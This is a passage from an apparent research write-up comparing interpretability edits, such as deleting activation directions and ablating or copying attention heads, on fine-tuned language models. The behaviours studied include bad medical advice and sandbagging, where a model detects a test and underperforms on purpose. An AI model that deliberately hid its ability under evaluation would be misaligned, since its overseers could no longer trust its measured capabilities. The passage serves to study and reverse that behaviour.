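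The two papers disagree about the role of MLPs. In *Routing Subspaces*, disabling selected MLP neurons reduced the gap by at most 1.25 percentage points, and the paper describes their activity as a result of a signal that attention had already written. But that fine-tuning changed only attention weights, and the neurons were a small selection from one layer, so disabling them was a much smaller edit than ablating three whole MLP layers. *How Language Models Learn to Deceive* also describes attention detecting the test first and MLPs then suppressing the correct answer, so both papers could be describing parts of the same process.

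Targeting attention heads as a group can also be useful. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) measures how strongly heads act together and finds that this changes when a model underperforms. Ablating the heads with the largest changes recovered some of the hidden ability and left honest accuracy largely intact. According to the paper, this doesn't establish a causal link between the head networks and the tendency to underperform.

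### Why the same kind of edit gives different results

The experiments differ in training, edit and control as well as in their results.

| Behaviour | Source of the behaviour | Edit | Random control | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice | Narrow fine-tuning | One direction deleted | On multiple-choice questions only | Unsafe answers fall from 29 to 18 of 36 |
| Bad medical advice | Narrow fine-tuning | 17 heads copied | On multiple-choice questions only | Unsafe answers fall from 29 to 1 of 36 |
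| Clarifying questions | General training | One direction deleted at 80 layers | On written answers | Non-answers fall from 44 to 14 of 100 |
| Underperformance in Gemma 2 2B | Narrow fine-tuning | One direction per layer deleted at four layers | On the same test questions | Gap falls from 28.3 to 0.7 points |

Deletion's effect on the medical behaviour looks smaller when measured by safe answers than by unsafe ones. The clean model gave one unsafe answer. Fine-tuning added 28, and deletion removed 11 of those, or 39%. Fine-tuning also reduced the number of safe answers by 27, and deletion restored seven, or 26%. The percentages differ because deletion increased the number of borderline answers from four to eight. Underperformance has no borderline category, because each multiple-choice answer is either right or wrong.

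The way researchers found the direction may matter more. A model that underperforms only in tests does well on one set of prompts and badly on another, so researchers can compare its own hidden states on the two sets. Llama likewise answers some requests and asks for clarification on others. The medical model gives bad advice almost all the time, so the researcher had to compare it with a different model. The difference between the two models includes everything the fine-tuning changed on medical prompts, perhaps the style of the answers as well as their safety. A direction fitted to the fine-tuned model's own safe and unsafe answers might work better, but only 3 of its 36 answers were safe, which leaves few safe examples to fit it on.
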